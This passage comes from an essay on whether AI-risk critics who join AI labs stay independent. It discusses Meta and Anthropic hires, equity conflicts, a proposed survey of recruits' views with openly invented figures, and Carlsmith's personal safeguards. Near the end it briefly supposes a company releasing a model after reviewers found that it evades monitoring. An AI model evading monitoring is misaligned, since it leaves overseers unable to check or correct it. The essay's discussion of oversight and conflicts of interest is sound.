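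More is known about what happened to two of the recruits. Greene became a director at Meta, where she leads work on government access to data, according to American University's *Robyn Greene*. She had also worked on surveillance as a campaigner, and technology companies and privacy groups often both oppose it, so her long stay doesn't necessarily mean she gave up her views.

Bankston spent four years at Meta, where he founded the AI policy team, and then returned to the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group. He told Bryant, in *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT*, that he could now "call B.S." when companies falsely claimed that something was impossible, and recognise when they were telling the truth. He credited much of what he did at Meta to his boss, Sherman, who had authority and supported him in unpopular arguments. In April 2026 the Center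 and four other organisations signed a Global Encryption Coalition (2026) statement asking Meta to reverse its decision on Instagram.

So at least one of the four returned to the critics' side, apparently still independent. Outsiders don't know what any of them argued in private meetings or how often they won. The case is evidence that companies don't always turn the critics they hire into defenders, but it can't show how often they do, or whether the four made Facebook more careful with people's data.

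### Insiders who still sound worried

Many lab staff have kept their fears, or at least still express them. Hubinger gave his warning after years at Anthropic, and Christiano's estimate of the coming year's risk rose after he joined OpenAI's board. Carlsmith kept arguing for capability restraint after joining Anthropic.

These examples show that a lab job doesn't always make people less worried, but not how often it does, because someone who has stopped worrying has no reason to announce it. A person may also keep their risk estimate but become more tolerant of the risk. Someone who once thought a 10% risk was a reason to halt might later see it as a reason to make sure their own company wins.

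Drake Thomas's willingness to give up all his Anthropic equity for a 1% better chance of survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that his opinion has been bought with shares. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once Anthropic's planned stock-market listing brought in billions. He may well be sincere, but nobody will offer him that trade. At the same rate, he should accept a delay that costs him 2% of his shares if it improves humanity's chances by 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure an improvement that small, so he would have to guess, and his shares could bias the guess even if he would gladly give them up for a certain gain.

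### When a changed mind is a good sign

Insiders see unreleased models, failed experiments and private plans, and some of what they see should change their minds. Bankston now says he is sceptical of "very broad and vague proposals" for regulating AI. His scepticism could come from four years on Meta's payroll, or equally from what he learned by trying to detect bias in an advertising system without knowing users' demographic details. He also says that even as a campaigner he listened to arguments about what was technically possible, so his view may not have changed much.

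One clue is whether people could have predicted the direction in which their views would move. Suppose a pessimist gives a lab's plan a 20% chance of working. They think there is a 25% chance that the inside evidence will be good, which would raise the figure to 50%, and a 75% chance that it will be bad, which would lower it to 10%. The average of the possible results has to equal the present estimate:

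0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

A pessimist who expects to become more hopeful, averaging over the evidence they might see, should either be more hopeful already or suspect that something other than evidence will persuade them. Likewise, if nearly all recruits at many labs over many years became more optimistic, learning alone probably wouldn't explain it. The same shift in a single group at one lab would be a much weaker sign of other influences, because the members all see the same evidence and could all be right to become more optimistic.

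### A before-and-after test

A lab could find out more by recording what pessimists believe before they start. Each recruit would give an outside surveyor the chance that the lab's plan fails, their reasons and a set of forecasts with dates. They would answer the same questions every year, and so would similar people who work elsewhere. The outsiders are necessary because news about AI changes everyone's opinions. The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

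| Average chance that the plan fails | At hiring | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimists the lab hired | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Similar people outside | 70% | 62% | −8 points |

The shift associated with joining is the difference between the two changes, which is −20 − (−8) = −12 points.

To find out how much of the 12-point drop comes from learning, the lab could show some of the outsiders the same internal evidence under a secrecy agreement. If their estimates also fell by about 12 points, the evidence would be enough to explain the drop. If they fell by only 3, friendship, money or something else about the job might account for the rest, although some things are hard to learn from a briefing. The short-term forecasts would also help, because recruits who are learning should become better than outsiders at predicting which safeguards will fail, while those who are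 softening may start to predict too few failures, particularly at their own company.

The survey must ask the same questions each time to show whether people's views have changed. Hubinger's estimates from 2024 and 2026 can't be used to tell whether he became more or less worried, because the first was for one route to catastrophe and the second was for human extinction within a decade. The surveyor should also describe a hypothetical release decision and ask each year whether the person would approve it, since someone could come to accept more risk without changing their estimate of it.

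Anyone surveying the recruits over time has to keep questioning those who leave. Suppose five recruits put the chance of failure at 90% and five put it at 50%, for an average of 70%. If three from the 90% group resign, the average among the rest falls to about 61% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Choosing the outsiders is harder, because people who turned down an offer from the lab may have distrusted it more from the start. Strong candidates the lab rejected only for lack of places would be a better match, but there may be few of them. If individual changes vary by about 20 points, a study would need roughly 45 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point difference. No lab is likely to hire that many pessimists in a year, so several labs would have to pool their results over several years.

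### Carlsmith's safeguards

Without such a study, a recruit has to take precautions alone. Carlsmith described his in unusual detail before he started at Anthropic, and other recruits could copy and improve on them.

He had already published his main views on AI and the reasoning behind them, which is his best protection because anyone can compare them with what he writes later. But he described the chance that AI destroys humanity's future only as "double-digit". His estimate could fall from 60% to 12% and still fit that description, so a recruit who copies him should give a number and a date.

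His agreement with Anthropic requires approval only for writing about his work there, though he must make clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated on what he plans to write. He still expected some friction from social pressure and from being busy. The agreement gives him the least freedom to write about his own work, the subject outsiders would most like to hear from him about.

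Carlsmith also planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views. This is the precaution most likely to lapse, since it has no schedule and a demanding job leaves little time for it. A recruit could meet a particular critic every month and give that person permission to say publicly, without revealing secrets, that the recruit seems to have changed. Carlsmith declined to promise that nothing he learned would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. That was reasonable, because someone who promised that could not be trusted to judge new evidence.

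He intended to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic and could cope if its shares lost value. This addresses dependence on a salary better than the incentive created by shares, because someone who can afford to lose valuable shares may still want to keep them.

He said that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave, and that if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped simply to admit it and go. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He did not say in his post how he would know that the time had come, and a reader asked him about this. A useful commitment would specify something that other people could observe, such as the company releasing a model after its own reviewers had found that it evades monitoring.

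Another commenter objected to Carlsmith taking shares at all, arguing that someone whose job is to help judge Claude's character should make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they conclude that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it, but he decided to take them for now and keep the question under review. His reasons included donations, his family, and the freedom to choose or fund his own work later. He also worried that if only safety staff were expected to give up shares, the large pay cut would push good researchers towards jobs making AI more capable.

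The commenter has the better argument about people who judge whether a model is safe. Planning to give the money away does not remove the conflict, because a donor also wants the shares to be worth more. The experiments with agents suggest that refusing shares would leave other biases in place, but that is no reason to keep a bias the lab can remove. It could replace the shares with cash of equal value and ask safety reviewers not to invest it in AI companies.
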